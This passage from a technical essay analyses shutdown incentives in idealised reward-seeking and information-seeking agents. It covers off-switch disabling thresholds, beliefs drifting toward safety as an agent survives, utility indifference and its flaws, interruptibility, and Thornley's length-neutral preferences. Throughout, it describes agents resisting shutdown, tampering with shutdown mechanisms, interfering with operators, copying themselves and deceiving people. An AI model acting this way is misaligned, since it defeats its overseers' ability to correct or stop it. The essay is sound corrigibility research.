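A designer also has to decide whether to count what an agent gained before the end. Leike and Hutter showed that two standard definitions of a reward agent's value differ on this. In their example, the agent chooses between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward.

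The "recursive" definition counts each reward when it arrives, so the first action is worth more. The "iterative" definition counts rewards only in histories that reach the planning horizon. The first action never leads to such a history, so it is worth 0 and the agent takes the tiny reward instead. The agent therefore fails to maximise the reward it expects to receive.

Leike and Hutter's Definition 8, the published information-seeking value, has the iterative form. Under this definition, if the planning horizon of the volcano probe from the earlier example extended beyond its destruction, the probe would get no credit for the 3 bits it could learn in the crater, so it would stay in orbit. Under a recursive definition, it would finish its work in orbit and then drop into the crater.

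The iterative form can also make an agent press an off switch that it had planned not to press. Suppose the agent leaves the mixture unnormalised and considers learning *R* bits before pressing the switch at the last step. In evaluating this plan, it counts only the histories in which it survives the press, so the plan is worth (*R* + 1)/2 bits. Never pressing is worth *R* bits, so the agent rejects the plan if *R* is above 1. But once it has learned the *R* bits and reaches the last step, only future gains count. Pressing is now worth 1/2 bit and waiting is worth nothing, so the agent presses the switch.

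With normalisation, as in Definition 8, the press is worth 0 bits because the agent assumes it will hear the click.

### Death or ignorance

All of this assumes that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter had to question this when they extended AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, which assign a value to a whole history.

On the death reading, a history ends where the predictions stop. Wyeth and Hutter show that every semimeasure corresponds to one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. Each finite history gets the probability that is lost at its last step. The designer assigns a utility to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and the agent maximises expected utility as usual.

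On the ignorance reading, the history continues but the hypothesis has stopped making predictions. The agent knows nothing about how the missing probability is divided among the possible continuations, so it considers every possible division. In the earlier example, a lamp lights with probability 0.6 and stays dark with probability 0.3, leaving 0.1 missing. The true chance of a lit lamp could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. The set of all distributions compatible with a semimeasure is called a credal set.

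To get a single number from such a set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary average. For a utility *f* that is never negative, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

where ν(*f* ≥ *b*) is the probability that the utility is guaranteed to reach the level *b*. Suppose a lit lamp is worth 1 and a dark one 0.5. The agent is certain to get at least 0.5, whichever way the missing probability falls, and it has a guaranteed chance of 0.6 of getting the other 0.5. The integral is therefore 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.

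The result is the lowest expected utility in the credal set, as if all the missing probability had gone to the worst continuation. An agent that maximises it chooses the policy whose worst case is best. The next table compares this with the death reading, in which an ending is worth 0.

| Reward for a lit lamp | Reward for a dark lamp | Value if missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance |
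|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The readings agree in the first row because the worst possible outcome has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral equals the standard recursive value (Theorem 11).

Their "perilous" environment does not meet the second condition, because its only rewards are 1 for the safe action and 2 for the risky one, which ends the interaction half the time. On the death reading, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for the risky policy is higher than 2/3 but do not give its value.

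The risky policy is now worth 4/3. The agent is sure of at least 1, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky action adds another 1 at each step that the agent survives, which is worth 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The safe policy is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers the risky one. If the designer added 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of the risky policy would fall back to 2/3 and the agent would choose the safe policy again, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

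Wyeth and Hutter also find that the ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, with estimates that never fall, another program can do the same for the Choquet value. The standard value on the death reading generally can't be approximated this way when rewards can be negative. The advantage is limited, because the known methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property.

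The death reading is more flexible because the designer can give an ended history any utility. The Choquet integral always gives such a history the utility of its worst continuation, so, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, it cannot express the most general utilities on the death reading.

### Why ignorance removes the wish to end

By the definition of the Choquet integral, an action that is certain to leave the agent without a prediction has the value of the worst continuation. No other action can be worth less, so the agent never strictly prefers an ending to carrying on, a consequence for shutdown that Wyeth and Hutter do not draw. The ignorance reading therefore has no counterpart to Martin and colleagues' result that an agent with negative rewards seeks death.

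Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change how the agent ranks the policies either, because it lowers the worst continuation as much as all the others. In the perilous environment, the risky policy beats the safe one by 1/3 whatever constant the designer subtracts. On the death reading, by contrast, subtracting 3 makes the agent prefer certain death to both policies.

The same reasoning removes the square agent's preference for ending the interaction. In the example with two hidden bits, it preferred an ending worth 0 to reading both bits for −1/4. On the ignorance reading, an interaction that breaks off at the start is worth −1, because the worst continuation is to wait twice, so the agent prefers to read the bits. Adding 1 to its utility reversed its preference on the death reading, but doesn't change it on the ignorance reading.

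These results describe how the agent treats missing probability, which on this reading no longer represents shutdown. To reason about an off switch, the agent needs another way to represent shutdown, such as a death percept or a permanently blank screen. It can then learn from the switch as in the death-percept model, where a press gives it 1 bit of information if it thinks the switch is equally likely to be live or a dummy.

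### When both readings give the same information

Wyeth and Hutter write that their framework covers both the entropy seeker and the square agent, but they do not mention the information seeker. To include it, a designer has to express information as a utility of the history that is continuous and never negative. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly.

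Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the need for continuity with an agent whose score is 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at step *t*. The agent always does better by waiting one more step, so it has no optimal policy. Measures of information are continuous if the agent has a finite lifetime, because nothing after the last step counts. If its lifetime is infinite, the distance between its final beliefs and its prior may not be continuous, since a run of surprising evidence could still overturn its beliefs after any number of steps.

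The simplest option is to add up the gains from each step. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the divergence between successive beliefs as the gain. It describes Inq, a reward agent that starts exploratory "expeditions" with a probability proportional to the information it expects from them. The divergence is never negative, so no continuation can reduce the total. If the agent could spend the rest of its life waiting without learning anything, the worst continuation would add 0, just as death does, and the two readings would agree.

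The death and ignorance readings can disagree if every continuation is informative. Suppose the two actions in the perilous environment reveal 1 and 2 new bits instead of giving rewards of 1 and 2, with the same discount and the same risk. On the death reading, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the agent counts on at least 1 bit at every later step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. Adding an action that teaches the agent nothing would make the readings agree again. The agent would have no use for this action, but having it available would make the agent more careful.

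The doubtful off switch is a harder test. The agent would learn 1 bit from any percept after a press, because the percept would rule out the live hypothesis, which predicts none. The worst continuation need not include this bit, because Wyeth and Hutter define a continuation from the last complete pair of action and percept. If no percept follows the press, the press is not part of a complete pair, so the worst continuation can replace it with waiting. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so the press is worth 1/2 bit on both readings.

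This feature of the definition is odd because the agent knows that it pressed the switch. If the worst continuation had to include the press, the agent would count 1 bit for certain on the ignorance reading. It would then press the switch first if *R* was below 2, the same limit as with a death percept.

### When further evidence can undo learning

The readings differ more if the agent's score depends only on how far its final beliefs are from its prior. In the earlier example, an agent went from 50% to 90% sure of a hypothesis, which put it 0.53 bits from its prior, and surprising evidence then returned it to 50%. This would happen if a test that is right 90% of the time gave a favourable result and then an unfavourable one.

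Suppose the history is cut short after the favourable result. On the death reading, the designer can credit the agent with the 0.53 bits. On the ignorance reading, the history scores zero because its worst continuation contains the unfavourable result.

The same happens if the agent scores a history by the fall in the entropy of its beliefs, as in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, even when it adds up the gains step by step. The intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so later evidence can undo an earlier gain.

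| Measure of learning | Broken-off history if missing probability is death | Broken-off history if it is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the divergences at each step | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Divergence of final beliefs from the prior | 0.53 | 0 |
| Sum of the falls in entropy | 0.53 | 0 |

The figures assume that the agent could wait without learning anything, or run the test again.

The scoring rule affects what the agent does when it has finished learning. Suppose it is 90% sure and has decided to run no more tests. If it is scored on its final beliefs and keeps that score when the interaction ends, it is indifferent between waiting and ending the interaction. On the ignorance reading, waiting is worth 0.53 bits and ending the interaction is worth 0. The agent therefore avoids ending the interaction even though it has nothing more to gain, as if evidence it never sees could erase what it has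 learned.

As in the switch example, that fear arises because the definition allows the worst continuation to include another test, even though the agent has decided not to run one. If continuations had to follow the agent's own policy, the agent would go on waiting, its beliefs would not change, and both readings would give 0.53 bits.

The case for pessimism is unsettled. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep" and concede that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise the probabilities instead. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth calls it an early conference paper without complete proofs and expects any application to safety to come much later.

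## Whether the agent believes it can be shut down

An agent weights the value its designer assigns to shutdown by how probable it thinks shutdown is, so an agent that considers its shutdown almost impossible will give up very little to prevent it. Martin and colleagues proved three theorems about how this probability changes with experience. An agent that keeps surviving comes to believe that it is safe, whether or not it is, because it can never observe its own death.

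### What an agent learns by surviving

The theorems compare a risky environment, which has missing probability after at least one history, with a safe version made by normalising it. In the lamp example, where 0.1 of the probability is missing, normalisation raises the chance of a lit lamp from 0.6 to 2/3 and the chance of a dark one from 0.3 to 1/3.

Both percepts are more likely in the safe environment than in the risky one. The ratio of the risky probability to the safe one is 0.6 ÷ (2/3) = 0.9 for a lit lamp and 0.3 ÷ (1/3) = 0.9 for a dark one. By Bayes' rule, each step the agent survives therefore multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9, which is the chance of surviving that step in the risky environment.

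Theorem 10 states the general result that the ratio of the agent's belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe version never rises, and that it falls whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it. Only the agent's death could raise the ratio, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an "observation selection effect".

If the agent starts out giving each environment a probability of 1/2, then after *n* survived steps the probability of the risky one is

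$$P(\text{risky})=\frac{0.9^n}{1+0.9^n}$$

The predicted chance of death at the next step is a tenth of this.

| Steps survived | Probability of the risky environment | Predicted chance of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. If 1,000 such agents started in the safe environment and 1,000 in the risky one, all of the first group and about 122 of the second would still be running after 20 steps. About 11% of the survivors would then be in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. But those 122 agents would still face a 10% chance of death at every step while estimating it at 1.1%.

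When the danger is great and agents expect it from the start, few survive long enough to be misled into believing they are safe. If the safe environment takes ten more bits to describe than the risky one, AIXI's prior makes the risky one 1,024 times as likely. The agent must survive 66 steps before it considers the two about equally likely, and its chance of surviving that long in the risky environment is only about one in a thousand.

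The other two theorems describe the long run. In a safe, computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death correctly tends to zero (Theorem 9). It also tends to zero in a risky, computable environment (Theorem 11). The proof of Theorem 11 shows that the total expected squared difference between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe version of the environment is finite, so the difference must tend to zero.

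Martin and colleagues state that this happens with probability 1 in the true environment. That guarantee alone can be empty, because an agent that faces a constant 10% risk has no chance of surviving forever. But their proof also bounds the error in the safe version, where the agent always survives, so the result does apply to an agent that happens to keep surviving.

The estimate goes to zero in both kinds of environment, so in the long run the agent can't use it to judge how dangerous its actions are. This supports Wyeth and Hutter's doubt that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

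### Why the theorems also apply to knowledge seekers

These theorems concern an agent's beliefs. They don't depend on rewards and hold for any sequence of actions, so they apply whatever the agent wants. Theorem 10 assumes only Bayes' rule and a set of hypotheses that includes the safe version. Theorem 11 also assumes AIXI's prior, which favours simple environments. Leike and Hutter give their knowledge seekers the same hypotheses and prior as AIXI, so these agents' beliefs shift towards the safe version in the same way.

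The drift matters only if the agent takes the danger into account when it plans. An agent that plans with normalised probabilities ignores missing probability, so it disregards the risk of death even before its beliefs drift. If the designer uses an explicit death percept instead, each step without one shifts the agent's beliefs in the same way. Receiving the death percept would make the agent certain that it was in the risky environment, but it could no longer act on that knowledge.

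An agent that does plan for the danger has less incentive to resist shutdown the longer it survives. Martin and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the earlier condition that an information seeker disables its switch when *pR* is greater than *c*. Suppose the 10% danger is that the operators press an off switch, that they will have only one more opportunity to press it, and that the agent loses 1 bit by disabling it. An agent with no experience puts the probability of a press at 5%, so it disables the switch if it has more than 20 bits left to learn. After surviving 20 earlier opportunities, it puts the probability at 1.1% and disables the switch only if it has more than 92 bits left. A reward agent's threshold would rise in the same way, measured in units of reward instead of bits.

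Operators might welcome this change, but it comes from misplaced confidence if the danger is real. A robot that has crossed an unstable bridge 20 times will take fewer precautions on the next crossing, even though the bridge is no safer.

### Dangers the agent has never tried

By surviving, an agent learns only about the risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that offers two actions. One is always safe and always returns the same percept, while the other is jumping off a cliff, which always kills the agent. They say that AIXI will never jump. Its history then contains only safe steps, which are equally likely in the true environment and in one where jumping is harmless. The relative odds AIXI gives the two environments therefore never change, and after a million steps it is as unsure whether jumping would kill it as it was at the start.

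This is consistent with Theorem 11, which covers only the actions the agent takes. AIXI becomes sure that it will not die on its present course, but it may still believe that it would die if it jumped.

At each step where operators could have pressed the off switch but didn't, the agent gets evidence that they rarely press it, but no evidence about what happens when they do. If nobody has ever pressed the switch, and the agent has no other evidence about its effect, the agent keeps its original belief that a press would end it. Its resistance may still fade because it comes to think a press is unlikely.

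Disabling the switch stops even this kind of learning. Suppose an agent is 50% sure that its operators are likely to press the switch. If it disables the switch immediately, it will observe the same things whether or not they were likely to press it, so its estimate stays at 50%. If it had left the switch alone and survived 20 steps, its estimate would have fallen to 11%. An agent that resists early therefore never learns whether it needed to, and it has the same reason to disable the next switch. This is an inference from the cliff example, which does not include a switch.

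A knowledge seeker may still explore the cliff, for example by dropping a stone over the edge. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent with a universal prior learns the value of its own policy but generally not the results of actions it does not take. A knowledge seeker does learn those results. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to its freedom to concentrate on exploration.

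Such evidence is not always available. *AIXIjs* notes that in the most general classes of environments there are always hypotheses the agent cannot falsify, because many environments look the same under the policy it follows. If no safe experiment can settle the question, an information seeker with nothing else to learn might jump, just as it would press an off switch it was not sure would work.

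### Pauses and permanent shutdown

An agent that operators have stopped and restarted has evidence about what pressing the shutdown button does. Under the hypothesis that every press shuts it down for good, any later percept has probability zero, so the first percept after a restart rules that hypothesis out.

This can change the agent's choice in the earlier example with 8 steps and 8 unknown bits, where the operators press the switch before step 3 with probability 1/2. The table covers the case where death is silent, a pause uses none of the agent's steps, and the agent can tell afterwards that it was paused.

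| What the agent believes about a press | Bits if it leaves the switch alone | Bits if it disables the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly final | 5 | 7 | Disable |
| Final or a pause, equally likely | 6.75 | 7 | Disable |
| Certainly a pause | 8 | 7 | Leave alone |

In the second row, the agent has a 3/4 chance of continuing after step 2, so it expects to read 2 + 3/4 × 6 = 6.5 bits. The other 0.25 bits are what it expects to learn about the switch. It still prefers to disable the switch, but after a single restart the third row would apply, and the agent would leave the switch alone. Martin and colleagues do not consider restarts, so these figures rest only on the definition of information gain.

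Evidence from restarts is also one-sided, because the agent can never observe a shutdown from which it does not return. However risky each shutdown is, the agent's record will contain only temporary ones. Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that its operators always restart it and that each shutdown has a 1/2 chance of being permanent. After five restarts, the probability of the second hypothesis has fallen from 1/2 to 1/33, because that hypothesis gave five restarts in a row a chance of only 1/32.

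Operators could reduce an agent's resistance by routinely stopping and restarting it. When they shut it down for good, it would have little reason to object, because it would expect to be restarted. But its cooperation would depend on a false belief, and it might start to resist if it found a plan to retire it.

The agent must also remember the earlier shutdowns. If the operators restore it from a copy made before they pressed the switch, its history won't include the press, so its beliefs will be the same as before the press.

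### What the agent can represent about its own hardware

An agent can believe that it can be shut down only if its hypotheses can describe what happens to it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it treats itself as acting on the environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a video-game player called Alexei, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He may experiment to learn which game he is playing, but he never has to think about the brain he plays it with.

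Alexei can still expect the screen to go dark, and AIXI can likewise consider environments in which its percepts stop after somebody presses a switch. But none of the environments it considers can compute AIXI's own choices, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. It can therefore foresee losing its percepts, but it cannot represent someone editing the program that selects its actions.

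Leike and Hutter's knowledge seekers have the same hypotheses and also stand outside the environment, so they should have the same blind spot. Such an agent might therefore resist a power cut but see no reason to resist a rewrite of its code. It could also damage its own hardware without realising it. Ring and Orseau's agents can foresee a rewrite because their model puts the code inside the environment.

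Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to remove the blind spot. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts both with a single universal distribution. They prove that, for certain sequences of actions, the probability that the agent gives to the correct percepts falls to zero, even in a trivial environment where each percept copies the action before it. However, in the proof an adversary can choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent itself would ever choose such a sequence.

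Normalising the joint distribution solves this problem for deterministic environments, whatever the actions are. But it also removes the missing probability that could have represented death.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier design by MIRI researchers. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", a device that makes those machines as hard to compute as the agent itself. This allows the hypotheses to describe the agent's own actions. The agent still has unlimited computing power, though, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. They do not prove anything about whether any of these designs would resist shutdown.

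An agent that could recognise itself as one machine among others might have more reason to protect its hardware. It would also have better evidence about its off switch, because it could watch what happened to similar machines. It might see that some are never switched back on, which it could not learn from its own history.

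## Making reward seekers and knowledge seekers indifferent to shutdown

A designer can make both a reward agent and an information seeker indifferent to shutdown by compensating them for it, and this method has the same faults for both. The compensated reward agent still pursues reward, but the compensated information seeker no longer pursues only information.

Reward seekers seem easier to make indifferent to shutdown, because the zero of a reward scale is only a convention and a designer can move it. For a knowledge seeker, zero is fixed, because zero information gain means that the agent's beliefs did not change. A designer who counts such a step as a loss gives the agent a different goal, in which it weighs learning against time.

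Adding a constant to each step's payoff does not make either agent indifferent to shutdown in general, because the right constant depends on the agent's prospects. Suppose an information seeker has 10 steps to read 8 unknown bits, one per step, and loses 0.8 bits for every step it stays on. If it has to run to the end, it expects a net 8 − 10 × 0.8 = 0 bits, so at the start it is indifferent to being shut down. If it can switch itself off, it will read the 8 bits first and then stop, for a net total of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 bits. It would then resist shutdown before it has read all the bits and seek it afterwards.

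### Paying the agent for what it would lose

Soares and colleagues began with a similar idea, giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. They proved that the agent will give something up to prevent the press if the reward is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high. The right amount can also change. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, it has more to lose by shutting down, so the original reward becomes too low.

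How much an information seeker can still learn changes with every bit it reads. If it has time to read all 8 bits, a fixed credit of 6 bits is right after two readings, when 6 bits are left, but too low after one and too high after three.

Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described in 2010, adjusts the payment to the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent has a normal utility function *U*<sub>N</sub> and a second one, *U*<sub>S</sub>, that rewards it for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, it gets *U*<sub>N</sub>. If someone does, it gets *U*<sub>S</sub> plus an adjustment that depends on its earlier action *a*:

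$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid \text{press};a]$$

The first term is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second is a penalty that cancels what it expects to get from *U*<sub>S</sub>. In a longer interaction, the agent needs a separate adjustment for every history.

In the earlier off-switch example, the agent has 10 steps and the operators press the switch before step 3 with probability 1/2. Let *U*<sub>S</sub> be 1 if the agent stops properly and 0 if it doesn't. After two steps, a reward agent that gets 1 unit per step could still earn 8 units. The adjustment is therefore 8 − 1 = 7, so the agent gets 1 + 7 = 8 if it stops. An information seeker with 8 unknown bits could still learn 6, so its adjustment is 6 − 1 = 5 and it gets 1 + 5 = 6 if it stops.

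The table shows how the payment changes each agent's choice. Disabling the switch takes one step and always works.

| Agent | Payment at shutdown | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward agent, 10 steps | None | 6 | 9 | Disable |
| Reward agent, 10 steps | 8 | 10 | 9 | Leave alone |
| Information seeker, 10 steps | None | 5 | 8 | Disable |
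| Information seeker, 10 steps | 6 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Information seeker, 8 steps | None | 5 | 7 | Disable |
| Information seeker, 8 steps | 6 | 8 | 7 | Leave alone |

The compensation removes the incentive to disable the switch in every case, but the information seeker with 10 steps might still disable it, because it has two steps to spare and loses nothing by doing so. Its designers would have to break the tie, for instance with a small penalty for tampering. The reward agent doesn't have this problem because it can use every step to earn reward.

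The payment doesn't change the reward agent's goal much, since a reward is whatever number the designer chooses to send. It changes the information seeker's goal more, because that agent gets a total of 8 bits after learning only 2. Once someone has pressed the switch, the information seeker gets 6 for stopping and 5 for carrying on, so its utility doesn't depend on how much it could learn by carrying on.

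Soares and colleagues prove that until the agent observes whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that has only its normal utility function and believes that nobody will press the button. It therefore explores as before. Unlike the knowledge seeker with normalised probabilities, it ignores only the possibility of a press, so it still has a reason to avoid a fire.

### Faults that both agents inherit

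An agent that ignores the chance that someone will press its shutdown button has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working, as in the earlier example of the heavy machinery. Suppose the information seeker can read one of the 8 bits only by taking apart the receiver for the stop signal. If it does so and nobody presses the button, it expects to learn 8 bits instead of 7. If someone does press the button, it can no longer stop properly, so *U*<sub>S</sub> falls from 1 to 0. But the penalty in the adjustment falls by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing. It therefore takes the receiver apart, as a reward agent would for one more unit of reward.

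Carey and Everitt (2023) add in *Human Control* that an indifferent agent will not necessarily make sure it receives the right instruction. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids the problem with the shutdown mechanism, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and can therefore take bad gambles.

Soares and colleagues found another fault, which they call managing the news. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10. Because the compensation makes a press worth the same amount, the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

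An information seeker would do the same if the coin determined whether an archive containing 6 unknown bits opened. Watching is worth 3 bits, and building the arm is worth 6.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose the operators intend to press the button if the archive opens, because they don't want the agent to read it. They then leave the button unpressed only if the archive stays locked, so the agent expects 0 bits. If it could stop the operators from reacting to the coin, it would expect 3 bits. It therefore has the incentive to interfere with them that the compensation was meant to remove.

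Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. Carey and Everitt describe one such design, causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent evaluates its plans as if someone outside the situation had set the instruction, regardless of what the coin showed. The archive is then worth 3 bits if nobody presses the button, whether or not the agent builds the arm, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

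Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose it gives equal weight to the button being pressed and not being pressed. Taking the receiver apart then gains it 1 bit if the button isn't pressed, but loses it the value of a proper shutdown if the button is pressed. It will leave the receiver alone if the designers make a proper shutdown worth more than 1 bit. But Carey and Everitt point out that the agent still has no incentive to inform people properly. An information seeker that discovered something alarming would have no reason to tell its operators, even though they might need to know it to decide whether to press the button.

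Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly objects that utility indifference neither ensures honesty nor makes the agent's successors obey shutdown commands. He instead gives the agent five separate utilities, for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and weights them so that the task cannot outweigh the safety utilities. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with an off switch, every optimal agent of this kind waits for a person's decision, and he extends the guarantee to longer games in which the agent learns its utilities imperfectly.

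The proof requires the task utility to have an upper limit. The utility of learning 8 bits has one, so an information seeker might fit the design, with learning as its task. But Nayebi's task utility depends on the state of the world rather than on the agent's beliefs, so somebody would have to extend the proof to cover learning. The agent would seek information only where doing so did not conflict with its four other utilities.

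### Interruptions during learning

Operators may want to interrupt an agent many times without ending its work. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 under the name safe interruptibility. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), they looked for ways to make learning agents that do not resist when people change the agents' actions, which could include shutting them down. Carey and Everitt describe their result as a variant of utility indifference for sequences of decisions.

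Interruptions can teach an agent to avoid its operators. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit for each visit to room A and 0.6 for each visit to room B, but its operators interrupt half of its visits to room A, and it earns nothing from those. If the robot judges the rooms by what it actually earns, room A is worth only 0.5, so it learns to prefer room B, where nobody interrupts it. It would keep choosing room A if it instead counted what it would have earned without interruptions. The same applies to an information seeker that learns 1 bit per visit to room A and 0.6 bits per visit to room B.

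An information seeker has a further reason to care about interruptions, because it can learn from them. If it doesn't know what makes its operators interrupt it, it can gain information by provoking interruptions. A reward seeker would do this only if the knowledge helped it earn more reward. To make an information seeker ignore interruptions completely, a designer would also have to exclude what it learns about them from its goal, which narrows the goal again.

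### A price for each observation

A designer can weaken an information seeker's resistance to shutdown more directly by penalizing it for every observation. The agent then stops exploring once the value of learning more falls below the penalty.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely and can run a test that is right 90% of the time. The first test has an expected gain of 0.53 bits and leaves the agent 90% sure of one hypothesis. A second test has an expected gain of 0.21 bits, and if its result agrees with the first, a third has an expected gain of 0.03 bits. No number of tests can make the agent completely certain, so the expected gain never reaches zero, and without a penalty to offset it, the agent always has some reason to stay on.

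Goldstein and Robinson describe similar behaviour in agents with other goals. An AI whose goal is to make exactly a thousand paperclips might count them repeatedly, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. They call this "entrenchment" and warn that it could lead an AI with a goal such as making at least a thousand paperclips to consume so many resources that it competes with people for them.

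Now suppose the information seeker receives a penalty of 0.3 bits for each test. The first test is worth 0.53 − 0.3 = 0.23 bits, so the agent runs it. A second test would gain 0.21 bits. There is also an 18% chance that its result would conflict with the first and return the agent to 50%, where another test would again be worth 0.23 bits. This possibility adds about 0.04 bits, for a total of 0.25. Since this is less than the penalty, the agent stops after one test. From then on it is indifferent to shutdown, because waiting brings neither a penalty nor new information.

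The price also weakens the agent's resistance before the first test. An agent shut down at that point loses only 0.23 bits with the price, whereas with unlimited time and no price it would lose the full bit that separates the two hypotheses.

The penalty has to apply to observations rather than time. If the agent were penalized 0.3 bits for every step it stayed on, waiting would be worse than shutdown, and it would try to shut itself down after the first test.

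A fixed penalty per observation works well here because each test tends to teach the agent less than the one before, but it works badly if every observation is equally informative. In the off-switch example with 8 unknown bits and 10 steps, a penalty of 0.3 bits leaves each reading worth 0.7. The agent expects to lose 1/2 × 6 × 0.7 = 2.1 bits to shutdown, so it still disables the switch. A penalty above 1 bit would make it indifferent, but it would then read nothing. A reward agent that earns the same amount for every step of work has the same problem, because no penalty would make it do some of the work and then stop wanting to do more.

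### When learning by others counts

An information seeker also loses less from shutdown if its score includes what others learn. The score of the square agent that Ring and Orseau studied already includes what a replacement program learns. A designer could apply the same principle to shutdown by scoring the agent on a shared record that its successors can read and extend.

Suppose the agent has 8 unknown bits to read. After two steps, when it has read 2 of them, the operators shut it down and immediately start a successor that has its record. The successor has 8 steps to read the other 6 bits, so the record will still contain all 8. If the successor starts three steps late, it can read only 5 of them, and one bit stays unknown. In the condition for disabling the switch, *pR* > *c*, *R* is now the information that nobody else would learn if the agent were shut down.

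Changing whose learning counts can also create new incentives. Suppose there are 20 unknown bits, and the agent reads one at each step while its successor reads two. If the agent stays on, the record will contain 10 bits after 10 steps. If the successor takes over after two steps, the record will contain 2 + 8 × 2 = 18, so the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown. If the operators want to end the whole project, no successor will continue the work, so the agent would resist shutdown as strongly as an ordinary information seeker and would also have a reason to protect the record and any successors.

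A reward agent could count its successors' rewards in the same way, but it would have a stronger incentive to copy itself, because two copies that each earn 1 unit per step earn twice as much as one. If two copies of a knowledge seeker read the same 8 bits, they add only 8 bits to their shared record, so more copies are useful to it only if they help it finish in time.

Orseau (2014), in *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, considered universal agents that can move or copy themselves to another place. If teleportation means starting a copy in one place and shutting down the original in another, the answer again depends on whose learning the agent counts. It loses everything it could still learn if it counts only what arrives at its original sensors, but nothing if it also counts what its copy learns, provided the copy has its memory and can explore as well as the original could.

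A designer might instead reward the agent for what its operators learn, so that it has a reason to keep them informed. The reward would have to depend on whether the operators' new beliefs were accurate. If it depended only on how much their beliefs changed, the agent could do well by deceiving them, because a convincing lie can change beliefs as much as a fact can.

### No preference between a short life and a long one

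In 2025, Elliott Thornley proposed designing agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, where length is the time until someone shuts the agent down. Such an agent would prefer learning 8 bits in 10 steps to learning 7 bits in 10 steps, but would have no preference between learning 8 bits in 10 steps and learning 2 bits in 2 steps.

Thornley's agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer history, which is different from being indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two histories, a small improvement to one makes it prefer that one. Thornley's agent would still have no preference if the longer history offered 1,000 bits. When it has no preference, it chooses at random.

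Thornley wanted preferences of this kind because of a result he had proved earlier. In the summary given by Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent that meets six conditions will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with it. Thorstad objects that people can ask the agent to shut down, and that the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's preferences may therefore want to comply, but a pure reward agent or information seeker does not care about them. To an information seeker, a request is mostly evidence that a press has become more likely, which gives it more reason to disable the button.

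Agents rarely choose between definite lengths, because they can seldom be sure when someone will shut them down. Thornley's argument therefore has to cover choices that only change the probability of each length. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. The agent has preferences between two uncertain prospects only if they give some probability to exactly the same lengths.
2. If the agent has no preference between several outcomes, it will not pay to make one of them more likely than another.
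3. It therefore never pays to make a longer life more likely. Thornley calls this neutrality.
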